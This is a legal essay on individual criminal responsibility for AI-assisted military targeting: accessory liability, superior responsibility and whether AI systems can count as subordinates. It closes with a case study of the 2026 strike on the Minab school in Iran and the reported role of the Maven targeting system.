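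The requirement that help be specifically directed at a crime would have given an AI company an excellent defence, because a targeting system that an army uses against both soldiers and civilians is general assistance of the kind Perišić gave. Without that requirement, the company's managers have to argue about what they knew and how much difference their product made. The requirement addressed a real worry, since almost every government that arms an ally at war knows that some of the ally's troops will commit crimes. But the rule that help must have a substantial effect on those crimes already excludes much ordinary trade, without protecting a supplier who knows exactly what the customer is doing.

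### Purpose and group crimes at the ICC

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Under that rule, the ICC would probably have acquitted Weizsäcker, who did not want the deportations to succeed. It might also have acquitted Tesch, if he cared only about sales. A prosecutor could reply that a person who knowingly helps again and again has made the crime's success part of his business. Judges might infer purpose from a long course of conduct, but they would have little basis for inferring it from a single signature.

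A prosecutor can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and who either aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. The second alternative requires knowledge but no purpose. The contractor who supplies a militia with targeting software only for the fee would probably not be liable under paragraph (c). But paragraph (d) may well be enough to convict him, because the militia is a group and he knows that it intends a massacre.

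The ICC convicted Katanga under paragraph (d). The majority required a significant contribution to the particular crimes, not merely to the group, and found that the weapons he helped to provide had given the fighters at Bogoro military superiority. They acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because these crimes were not part of the fighters' common purpose. Judge Van den Wyngaert dissented, partly because the majority switched to paragraph (d) after the evidence had closed and Katanga had defended himself against a different theory.

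In 2024 the court used paragraph (d) again, to convict Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz of some of the crimes that Islamist groups committed in Timbuktu in 2012. He was a leading member of their police, and his work included writing and signing reports on suspects for the Islamic court, which had people flogged. His reports helped the system to function, although he didn't pass the sentences.

### The reviewer, the data officer and the legal adviser

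In the original military chain nobody committed a crime, so nobody could have assisted one. If the commander and the analyst instead agree to keep ten old depots on the list although families now live there, and the agent strikes the depots, the two are principals with a common plan.

The data officer has seen an email about the plan. He thinks the plan is wrong, but he is afraid of losing his job and certifies that the records are up to date. Whether he is criminally responsible for assisting depends on the rule the court applies.

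| Rule | Required state of mind | Is the reluctant data officer guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Customary law | Knows that he is assisting a crime | Yes |
| Article 25(3)(c) | Acts for the purpose of facilitating it | Probably not |
| Article 25(3)(d) | Knows that a group intends to commit it | Probably |

The data officer's contribution is easy to prove, because the certificate stops the legal adviser and the operator from asking questions. If the commander had acted alone, there would be no group, and paragraph (d) would not apply. Oddly, the data officer's guilt at the ICC could therefore depend on whether the analyst had joined the plan.

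The legal adviser's position is closest to Weizsäcker's. If the adviser has read the same email and writes "no legal objection", privately believing that the attack is criminal makes no difference. Silence could also count as assistance if the adviser has a duty to speak and the commander treats silence as clearance. An adviser who writes that the attack is unlawful and is overruled by the commander has not assisted the crime. But an adviser who objects, then signs the next day after an angry telephone call, has probably made their own position worse, because the objection proves they knew the attack was unlawful.

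The reviewer certified the agent before anyone had thought of the plan. Ignorance protects the reviewer, because nobody can knowingly assist a crime they don't know about, but the passage of time alone would not. Renewing the certificate after learning how the commander is using the agent would be a new act of assistance, and the reviewer could no longer claim ignorance. Leaving an existing certificate in force is harder to judge, because the prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer had both a legal duty and the power to withdraw it.

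### AI vendors

Coco thinks a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client means to use it for crimes, may be liable under Article 25(3)(d). Maintenance could prove the more important basis for liability. Tesch's firm had no further control over a tin of gas once it had left the factory, but a company that hosts an AI system on its own servers continues to supply it every day, and may be able to see what the customer asks for and switch the system off.

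Suppose a vendor sells an army a system that ranks buildings as targets. At the time of the sale, the sales director knows only that the army is fighting a war, which is not enough to convict her of assisting a crime. Six months later, a human rights group sends her a list of 40 strikes on occupied homes, and her engineers confirm from the logs that the army had marked those buildings as residential before the system ranked them. If she then renews the contract, a prosecutor can argue that she knows what she is assisting. A vendor who has arranged not to see the logs would be harder to convict.

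Even in the stronger case, the defence would dispute how specific her knowledge was. Coco's example of an intelligence officer raises the same difficulty. The officer oversees the development of a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government later uses it to round them up. Coco suggests that the officer may be guilty of aiding persecution where the law requires only knowledge, since he was aware of the system's biases and its "concrete potential for misuse". But a court would want evidence that he knew misuse was probable and not just possible, such as a ministry's request for a list of one group's home addresses.

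A developer can also influence the people who commit a crime. Coco imagines an engineer who programs a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against a minority, knowing that this will escalate the persecution. If mobs then attack, the engineer may be guilty of instigating the crime, provided that the posts helped to persuade attackers who had not already made up their minds.

The ICC can try only individuals, so a prosecutor there would have to find an employee who both knew about the crimes and influenced the supply. That could be hard in a large company, where the engineer who reads the logs may never speak to the executive who signs the contract. Some national courts can convict the company itself.

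### Proceedings against companies in 2026

The case closest to an AI vendor's, a suit against Cisco and two of its executives, ended in June 2026 without a ruling on what the company had done. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China suppresses, alleged that Cisco had aided torture and other crimes by developing surveillance technology that let the Chinese authorities identify and catch them. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that American courts may not create new rights to sue for breaches of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, so Cisco could not be liable under that statute for aiding such breaches. The court also held that a 1991 statute, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, doesn't extend to those who help the torturer.

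Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had shut out virtually all future plaintiffs with such claims, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026). The ruling concerns civil claims and does not change the criminal test, but it removes a way for victims to obtain a company's internal documents when no prosecutor is interested.

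French prosecutors have had more success, though not yet on complicity in international crimes. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge and former executives of financing terrorism. The company had paid nearly €5.6 million to armed groups and intermediaries to keep a factory in northern Syria running, and its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, was sentenced to six years in prison, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie*. Lafont's lawyer said his client would appeal. JusticeInfo's *War and business* reports that Christian Herrault, who the court said led negotiations with Islamic State, was sentenced to five years and fined €225,000.

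French law punishes financing terrorism whether or not an attack follows, so prosecutors did not have to connect Lafarge's payments to a killing. To convict the company of complicity in crimes against humanity, they would have to show that the payments facilitated those crimes, and that investigation continues. In 2021 France's highest criminal court made the mental element easier to prove by holding that an accomplice need only know that others are committing or will commit such crimes. It also held that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose can be enough for complicity, even if the company's motive is commercial. An AI vendor that supplies an ordinary army could argue that its case is different, because the army's purpose is not exclusively criminal.

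A Swedish trial concerns former executives of a company that allegedly sought an army's help, rather than supplying the army. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, who worked for Lundin Oil, are accused of complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan. Prosecutors say the company asked Sudan's government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this meant seizing the area by force, according to ThePrint. Both men deny the charges. The prosecution has asked for prison sentences of ten years for Lundin and six for Schneiter, as Arab News reported in *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026). The hearings ended in May 2026 after more than two and a half years. The court had planned to deliver its judgment on 3 December, but has moved the date to 17 February 2027 because it needs more time to write it, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity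 in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

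## Superiors who fail to prevent or punish

Superior responsibility, often called command responsibility, applies to people who fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes or to punish them afterwards. Unlike an accessory, a superior can be guilty without having assisted the crime. In an approval chain, the doctrine could apply to a general who never signed or ordered anything but heard that his staff were targeting homes and let them continue.

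A prosecutor must prove that subordinates committed a crime and that the accused had effective control over them. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused knew or had reason to know about the crime and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Coco notes that the duties to prevent and to punish are separate. A commander who learns of a massacre too late to stop it can therefore be guilty if he lets the killers go unpunished.

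### From Yamashita to Orić

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. Japanese troops had murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita said he had not known of the killings, and prosecutors had no order from him to kill anyone. An American military commission sentenced him to death because the atrocities were widespread and he had failed to control his troops. It did not clearly state whether he had known.

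The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and were now punishing him for losing control. A commander who loses contact with an AI agent because the enemy jams his signals could make a similar complaint.

The ICTY required much clearer proof of control and knowledge. Its leading case concerned the Čelebići camp in Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured Serb prisoners in 1992. In 1998 the trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an influential local figure who had no command over it. The appeals judges agreed in 2001 that a superior must have the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and that even strong influence is not enough. They also held that a superior has "reason to know" of crimes only if information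 available to him put him on notice, and that he has no general duty to seek out such information.

Sefer Halilović, a senior Bosnian army officer, was tried for murders that soldiers committed in two villages in September 1993. Prosecutors said he had commanded the operation. The judges acquitted him in 2005 because they weren't satisfied that he had effective control over the killers, and the appeals judges upheld the acquittal.

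In 2006, trial judges sentenced Naser Orić, who had commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, to two years in prison for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb prisoners. They linked him to these crimes through the military police, whose commander, Atif Krdžić, was the only culpable subordinate they identified. The appeals judges had no doubt that grave crimes had occurred, but they acquitted Orić in 2008 because the trial judges had never decided whether Krdžić was criminally responsible for them, or whether Orić knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's conduct.

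A prosecutor doesn't always have to name the subordinates who committed the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, cite the Orić appeal for the rule that a commander needn't know exactly who the perpetrators were, only that they were his subordinates. But a civilian's death and a badly run headquarters don't prove that any subordinate committed a crime.

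### Article 28 and civilian superiors

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different standards of knowledge for soldiers and civilians.

| Superior | Required knowledge of the subordinates' crimes |
|---|---|
| Any superior at the ICTY or ICTR | Knew, or had information that gave reason to know |
| Military commander at the ICC | Knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances |
| Civilian superior at the ICC | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

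Under the military standard, a commander can be guilty through negligence. Judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the Congolese politician, held in 2009 that the standard requires commanders to take active steps to find out what their troops are doing. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander therefore can't plead ignorance of technology, and must scrutinise the information a weapon provides instead of assuming it is right. The test is still what a reasonable commander would have known, so someone who investigates properly but reaches a wrong conclusion may be innocent.

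A soldier who attacks civilians is guilty only if he intends to, but his commander can be guilty merely for carelessly failing to discover what the soldier was doing. This difference explains much of the appeal of superior responsibility in AI cases.

Civilian superiors have more protection because the standard of knowledge is higher and the crimes must concern activities within their effective responsibility and control. A factory manager, for example, isn't normally responsible for what a clerk does at weekends.

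The best-known civilian precedent is the case of Alfred Musema, the director of a state tea factory in Gisovu, Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, some of his employees joined attacks on Tutsi refugees in the hills of Bisesero, wearing factory uniforms and travelling in factory vehicles. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda sentenced him to life in prison in 2000. It held that he was the employees' superior because he had legal and practical power over them, including the power to dismiss them. The judges didn't find that he controlled the other local people who took part, including villagers who grew tea for the factory.

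The Musema case shows that a company director can be a superior, but it is a weak precedent for convicting a director who only failed to act. Musema was present at attacks and fired at refugees himself, so the court also convicted him for his own acts.

Suppose the AI vendor's sales director becomes an accessory by renewing the army's contract when she knows that the army is using the system to attack homes. Buchan and Tsagourias note that superiors can be responsible for subordinates who assist crimes as well as those who commit them. If she warns her chief executive and he tells her to stop sending such reports, he has probably disregarded clear information. If he carelessly never opens her email, a court could say that he should have known, but that is not enough to hold a civilian superior responsible at the ICC.

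### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

In October 2002, Bemba sent about 1,500 soldiers from his militia into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a rebellion. Over the next five months, the soldiers murdered and raped civilians and looted their homes. In March 2016 the trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba as the soldiers' commander, and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. It was the ICC's first conviction for superior responsibility.

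Although Bemba had stayed mostly in Congo, the trial judges found that he had effective control, using a list of signs that Buchan and Tsagourias reproduce. Signs of control include the ability to issue orders and get soldiers to follow them, discipline or replace soldiers, control their weapons and communications, and withdraw them from the fighting. Signs of a lack of control include soldiers who ignore orders and intermediaries who obstruct the commander.

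Bemba had responded to reports of crimes by ordering an inquiry, putting seven soldiers on trial for looting, warning his troops in a speech and sending a commission to a border town to look for stolen goods. The trial judges considered these measures grossly inadequate. They thought he could also have trained the troops properly, given clear orders against crimes, replaced officers and withdrawn his forces.

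On appeal, the ICC (2018) acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority first removed many incidents that it found were not properly part of the charges, leaving one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of looting. Bemba's lawyers had argued that without specific incidents, the rape charge would cover 141 days and about 623,000 square kilometres. If a commander's AI agent carried out thousands of strikes, prosecutors would be wise to list the individual strikes in the charges.

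The majority then decided that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing Bemba's response to the remaining crimes. Article 28, as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba* in the International Law Reports, requires a commander to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power". The majority held that this doesn't mean every conceivable measure. A commander may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, and judges shouldn't compare what he did with a list of things that, in hindsight, he might have done.

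The majority also thought the trial judges had not appreciated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country. In the majority's view, they had ignored his claim that he wrote to the country's prime minister to ask for an investigation, and had let his supposed motive, protecting his militia's reputation, influence how they judged everything he did. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the majority as adding that judges can't fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". If he sets up an independent inquiry, he has to leave it free to do its work.

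In an opinion published with the judgment, the two dissenting judges wrote that they would have confirmed the conviction (ICC, 2018). Outside critics mostly attacked how the majority treated distance. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* points out that the trial judges had considered Bemba's location, and warns that commanders could use distance to avoid their duties. An expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" call for a high standard, and that the majority's standard was quite low. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* doubts that the trial judges relied on motive as heavily as the majority said, and argues that motive can help show whether a measure was reasonable.

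Distance would be a weaker excuse for someone commanding AI agents if he can watch live video and read a log of every strike. He might still need a foreign government's help to find witnesses, but not to switch the agents off. The ruling on inquiries could help him more, because if he orders an independent audit and it misses a serious fault, he can say he took a reasonable measure. He would lose that protection if he knew the auditors lacked access to the target database and he could have granted it.

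### The dispute over causation

Under Article 28, the crimes must be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The ICTY had no such requirement, and it is hard to apply to a failure to punish. A commander who lets a murderer go free can't have caused a murder that had already happened, although he may encourage later murders.

The ICC has never settled how strong the link between a commander's failure and the crime must be. Suppose an analyst deliberately puts occupied homes on the target list. His commander should have ordered weekly spot checks, which would have had a 60% chance of exposing the analyst in time. It is unclear whether that chance is high enough to establish the link.

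| Judges in the Bemba case | Required link | Is it met here? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial judges, 2009 | The failure increased the risk of the crime | Yes |
| Judge Steiner, and the two dissenters on appeal | It is highly probable that proper control would have prevented the crime | Doubtful |
| Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, in the appeal majority | None | Not needed |

In 2016 the judges at Bemba's trial said it would be enough to show that the crimes wouldn't have happened if he had exercised control properly, but they didn't require this. A 60% chance that proper control would have prevented the crimes wouldn't meet that test, because it must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

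Buchan and Tsagourias think the dispute matters little, because a commander who could have prevented a crime and didn't has failed to exercise proper control, and that failure already connects him to the crime. But if that failure is enough, the words "a result of" add almost nothing to Article 28. The pre-trial judges' test gives those words some meaning without requiring a court to reconstruct exactly what would have happened if the commander had acted.

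### Who is whose subordinate in an approval chain

In the military chain, the commander is probably the superior of the analyst and the operator. But the data officer may work for an intelligence agency and the reviewer for a procurement office. The commander can refuse to use their work, but if he can't give them orders or have them punished, he has influence over them, not effective control.

More than one person can have effective control, so the data officer's own chief could be responsible for him. Suppose the data officer falsifies the depot's record because he wants to kill the caretaker, and his chief has ignored two complaints about altered records. If the chief is a military commander, Article 28 fits well, because the data officer has committed a crime and the complaints should have led the chief to investigate. A colleague from another agency who saw the same complaints would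 have no duty under the doctrine, because he isn't the data officer's superior.

In the original chain, the analyst's honest mistake was not a war crime, so his commander had no crime to prevent or punish. This holds even though the commander should have known his analysts were careless, because the negligence standard in Article 28 applies only to a superior's knowledge of subordinates' crimes.

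At a court like the ICTY, analysts who recklessly approved targets could be guilty of attacking civilians. A commander who knew that they approved doubtful targets and tolerated it could then be guilty as their superior. At the ICC, the reckless analysts would not be guilty of that crime, so the commander would not be guilty as their superior either.

### Treating the AI system as a subordinate

Some scholars would avoid the problem by treating the machine as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias take this approach to autonomous cyber weapons, such as malware that finds and attacks computer networks without further instructions. They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles his relationship with soldiers, who also make their own decisions within a system of orders and supervision.

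They accept that effective control depends on the weapon. A commander who can limit its targets, monitor it and abort its mission may have enough control. At the other extreme, they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The site's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm couldn't communicate with it once it was inside. A weapon can also act too fast to supervise. If it reports its next target and attacks nanoseconds later, the commander may have no time to read the report.

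Punishing software makes no sense, but Article 28 refers to repressing crimes, which Buchan and Tsagourias say can include correcting a defect or taking the weapon out of service. Their argument also requires the weapon to have committed a crime. They suggest that software might meet the Statute's definition of knowledge, since it can detect circumstances and predict consequences, but they prefer to argue that a forbidden act is enough. They say that if a soldier with a severe mental impairment killed civilians, his commander could still be responsible for failing to stop him, even though the soldier wasn't guilty.

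Spadaro answers that such a soldier is an exception, whereas no machine can ever form a guilty mind. She adds that many signs of effective control, such as discipline, promotion and shared ideology, make sense only for people. Soldiers bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and the threat of punishment can deter them. She concludes that a commander can't have effective control over a weapon in the legal sense, because he can neither punish it nor send it to a prosecutor.

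That last step may go too far, because the usual definition requires the ability to prevent *or* punish, and switching off a weapon prevents what it would have done. Her objection about the missing crime is much stronger. If a forbidden act were enough without a crime, there would be no obvious reason to limit the rule to machines. A commander could then become a war criminal because he should have foreseen a human soldier's honest mistake. The rule would close the gap in the military chain, but only by punishing negligence in a way the Statute's drafters generally avoided.

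### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy extend the idea to decision-support systems, which they call "digital subordinates". A commander normally has to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline those responsible. For an AI system, they would treat design and testing as training, require commanders to monitor the system and be able to halt it, and direct discipline at the humans behind it. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as *de facto* commanders of the parts of the system they influence.

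This is a sensible description of good supervision, and even Spadaro thinks the doctrine helps to define what superiors should do to prevent war crimes involving autonomous weapons. But it has serious problems as a basis for convictions. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that decision-support systems don't make decisions autonomously, and the analyst who accepts a recommendation is already the commander's subordinate. If he knowingly approves an attack on a home, the ordinary doctrine applies. If he makes an honest mistake, there is no underlying crime, and calling the software a subordinate doesn't create one.

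The proposal also stretches the meaning of "commander". A developer who finished her work two years ago may have influenced the choice of every target, but she can't stop today's strike. Buchan and Tsagourias accept machines as subordinates, but they would not count manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise a weapon as commanders. They would count a programmer as one only in very exceptional cases, where he and the military commander controlled the weapon together.

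Most developers and many procurement officers are also civilians. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the "should have known" standard, but at the ICC that standard covers only military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders. A prosecutor would have to show that a programmer effectively acted as a military commander, or that the programmer consciously disregarded clear information about crimes.

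### Command accountability

James Kraska, an American scholar of military law, thinks there is no accountability gap. In a 2021 article he argued that a military commander is always directly accountable for the weapons and tactics he uses, including AI. Spadaro notes that Kraska's concept of command accountability is broader than criminal responsibility, because it includes administrative and other non-judicial measures. For example, an army can dismiss a commander after a disastrous strike without proving that anyone committed a war crime.

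This describes military life well. An army doesn't usually excuse a commander because a subordinate or a machine made the mistake, and an officer who expects to lose his post has a strong reason to test a system before using it. But a commander can lose his post over the caretaker's death without being guilty of a crime, and his removal doesn't settle who is criminally responsible. Command accountability also depends on his superiors, who may prefer not to investigate a system they bought.

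Command responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility will have to shift as weapons gain autonomy, and that officials who acquired a system may deserve more blame for foreseeable violations than the commander who received it. Their point is fair if those officials hid a bad test result. If they gave the result to the commander and he used the system anyway, both may be to blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holds the chain of command morally culpable for authorising a system that it can't reliably understand in the circumstances. That would include both the officials and the commander.

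### Leaving a faulty system in service

Suppose the agent in the military chain hits three occupied homes in a week. An engineer tells the commander that the agent accepts any building with a military record, however old the record. The commander keeps using the agent to maintain the pace of strikes, and the following week it kills a family. The operators don't know about the defect.

*Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2026) seems to give two answers to this kind of case. It says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies, but later calls it a key way to hold commanders liable for deploying weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. The first statement fits the law better because no subordinate committed a crime. The operators made an honest mistake, and the agent is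 not a person.

Direct commission is the better charge, because continuing to use a weapon is the commander's own decision. Gaeta argues that whoever uses the weapon performs the act of attacking, and the commander uses it again each time he approves a list and has the agent started. The engineer's warning is then evidence of what the commander knew, though it would probably show only recklessness, not the near certainty that the ICC requires.

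A prosecutor at the ICC might therefore prefer Article 28, where negligence is enough. But it would be strange to count software as a subordinate for this purpose. An officer who carelessly fires an ordinary missile at a home is not guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, yet the same carelessness could make him a war criminal if the missile selected the home itself. There may be good reasons to demand more care from people who use autonomous weapons, but states should adopt such a rule openly. Coco mentions that superior responsibility could cover AI systems if it were treated as a separate offence of failing to act, but thinks this might require significant legal development.

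The doctrine would apply if the operators had known what was on the list. If they saw that families lived in the buildings and started the agent anyway, they would be guilty of a crime, and a superior who knew and did nothing could be guilty too, even if he had never approved a target.

The choice of charge also matters when a new commander takes over. In 2003 the ICTY's appeals judges held, by three votes to two, that a superior isn't responsible for crimes that subordinates committed before he took command. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, arguing that a new commander who learns of a weapon's past crimes has a duty to fix or withdraw it. They add that if he keeps using it and it commits more war crimes, prosecutors could charge him as a perpetrator or accomplice. Under that charge, he isn't responsible for the three homes the agent hit before he arrived, but the report about them is evidence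 of what he knew when he restarted the agent.

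## A military test: the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. As in the military test chain, an old record described a civilian building as a military one, and several people could have checked it. Unlike the approvers in the test chain, some of the people who approved this strike had reportedly seen warnings.

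Sources disagree on how many people died. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier official total from 168 to 156, a figure that includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Legal analyses from the spring mostly give figures between 165 and 175. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but it also taught boys, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

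### The chain behind the strike

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Kumar (2026) reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch show a wall went up between the school and the base in 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and a government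 watchdog warned about the system's deficiencies in 2020.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, therefore still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, used the agency's data to produce coordinates for the strike.

CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war. Asking intelligence agencies to vet them is optional, and it is unclear whether CENTCOM did so. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

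The most serious allegation, which Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the target-development software displayed the alerts, and that analysts couldn't update everything in time. The sources are anonymous, and CNN doesn't name the commanders.

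The military had also lost many of the people whose job was to reduce civilian harm. Kumar cites a ProPublica investigation that found 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had been cut under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth had also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. One former Pentagon official has speculated that the cuts contributed to the strike. To prove this, an investigator would have to show that one of the lost teams would have examined this site or corrected its record.

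### The disputed role of Maven

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people who spoke to the Washington Post, reported that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Palantir's Maven in the campaign. The Decoder reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab, and blamed an ordinary human mistake. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site.

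Both accounts could be true. A system that reads an outdated database will recommend the buildings that the database wrongly lists, but the original mistake is still human. In the legal analysis for Just Security, Joseph Orenstein worries that software may have "laundered" the old label by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

What Maven displayed would matter more in court than whether it recommended the school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo explains that such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to check it. She argues that failing to set up these functions properly would breach the duty to take precautions. If the alerts that CNN's sources describe appeared on the screen, an officer could hardly claim that the software misled them. If Maven presented the school as a target without showing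 the age of the data, the officer would have a better defence, and investigators should look at whoever chose the settings.

### The Pentagon inquiry and the UN's findings

Within a week of the strike, initial damage assessments indicated that American forces had hit the school. In March, Hegseth announced a formal inquiry led by a general from outside CENTCOM. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that such an inquiry is administrative. The investigating officer can recommend discipline but must refer any evidence of a crime to military criminal investigators. A study of more than 200 earlier inquiries, cited in the article, found that the military relied mainly on its own records and rarely interviewed survivors. The same approach would be a serious weakness here, because this case concerns a faulty military record.

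The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, according to lawmakers, and CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the details. Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official said the inquiry replaced that review, and that the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, and the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". CNN's July account mentions no disciplinary action against anyone in the chain.

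In September the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible (*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike*, 2026). This claim is not a published finding.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions on 17 September. According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission found that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, and that it was a war crime. Rona suggests that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission can't convict anyone, and a criminal court would still have to decide which individuals were reckless.

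### Why lawyers disagree about whether it was a war crime

Most lawyers who have written about Minab think the military probably failed to take feasible precautions. More than 100 American experts in international law said in April that the strike likely broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

In March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, Orenstein wrote that a war crimes conviction was unlikely because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. He also doubted that command responsibility would apply unless commanders knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information. At the ICC, however, conscious disregard is the test only for civilian superiors, and the greater obstacle to command responsibility is that a subordinate must have committed a crime.

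Bo goes much further than Orenstein. She argues that the failures were so obvious, and their result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the people who chose the target either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Her argument about risk is plausible, especially given the reports of warnings. Her argument about intent is weaker, because an officer who wanted to destroy a naval base had no reason to waste missiles on a school.

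Kumar would also treat recklessness as enough, citing the ICTY's cases and the Red Cross's study of customary law. But she notes that the US military generally reads "willfully" as requiring a deliberate act. An American investigator and a foreign prosecutor could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether the strike was a war crime.

The UN mission called the strike indiscriminate, which raises another difficulty. Rona pointed out in his earlier article that lawyers normally use this term when an attacker is indifferent to what the weapon will hit. The missiles at Minab hit the building officers had selected. Under Additional Protocol I, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, and a commander who believed the school was a barracks didn't know that. A prosecutor might do better to charge a reckless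 attack on civilians, as the ICTY's case law allows.

In November, after the UN report, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examined whether the strike violated the law of war. They then wrote a second part on American accountability.

### Which people could be guilty

The table sets out the reported chain. "Court-martial" means a trial under American military law.

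| Role | Doctrine that fits best | Missing fact that would decide it | Possible court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who noticed the school in 2019 | Probably none | Whether the analyst also had to alert the database's staff | Court-martial, if in uniform |
| DIA staff who maintained the record | Dereliction of duty | Who had to update the entry, and whether they could see the note | Court-martial, if in uniform |
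| CENTCOM targeting officers | Dereliction, or a reckless attack on civilians | Whether they saw an alert on this site's record | Court-martial or foreign court |
| Legal adviser | Dereliction, or aiding a reckless attack | Whether the file showed the age of the evidence | Court-martial or foreign court |
| Commanders who approved the strike | Direct commission through recklessness | What the warnings said and why they bypassed them | Court-martial, US federal court or foreign court |
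| Missile crew | None, because of mistake of fact | Whether they learned it was a school in time to stop a missile | Court-martial |
| Hegseth | Superior responsibility | Whether a subordinate committed a crime, and what Hegseth knew | Foreign court |
| Maven's suppliers | None on the reported facts | Whether they knew of a crime and kept assisting it | US federal court or foreign court |

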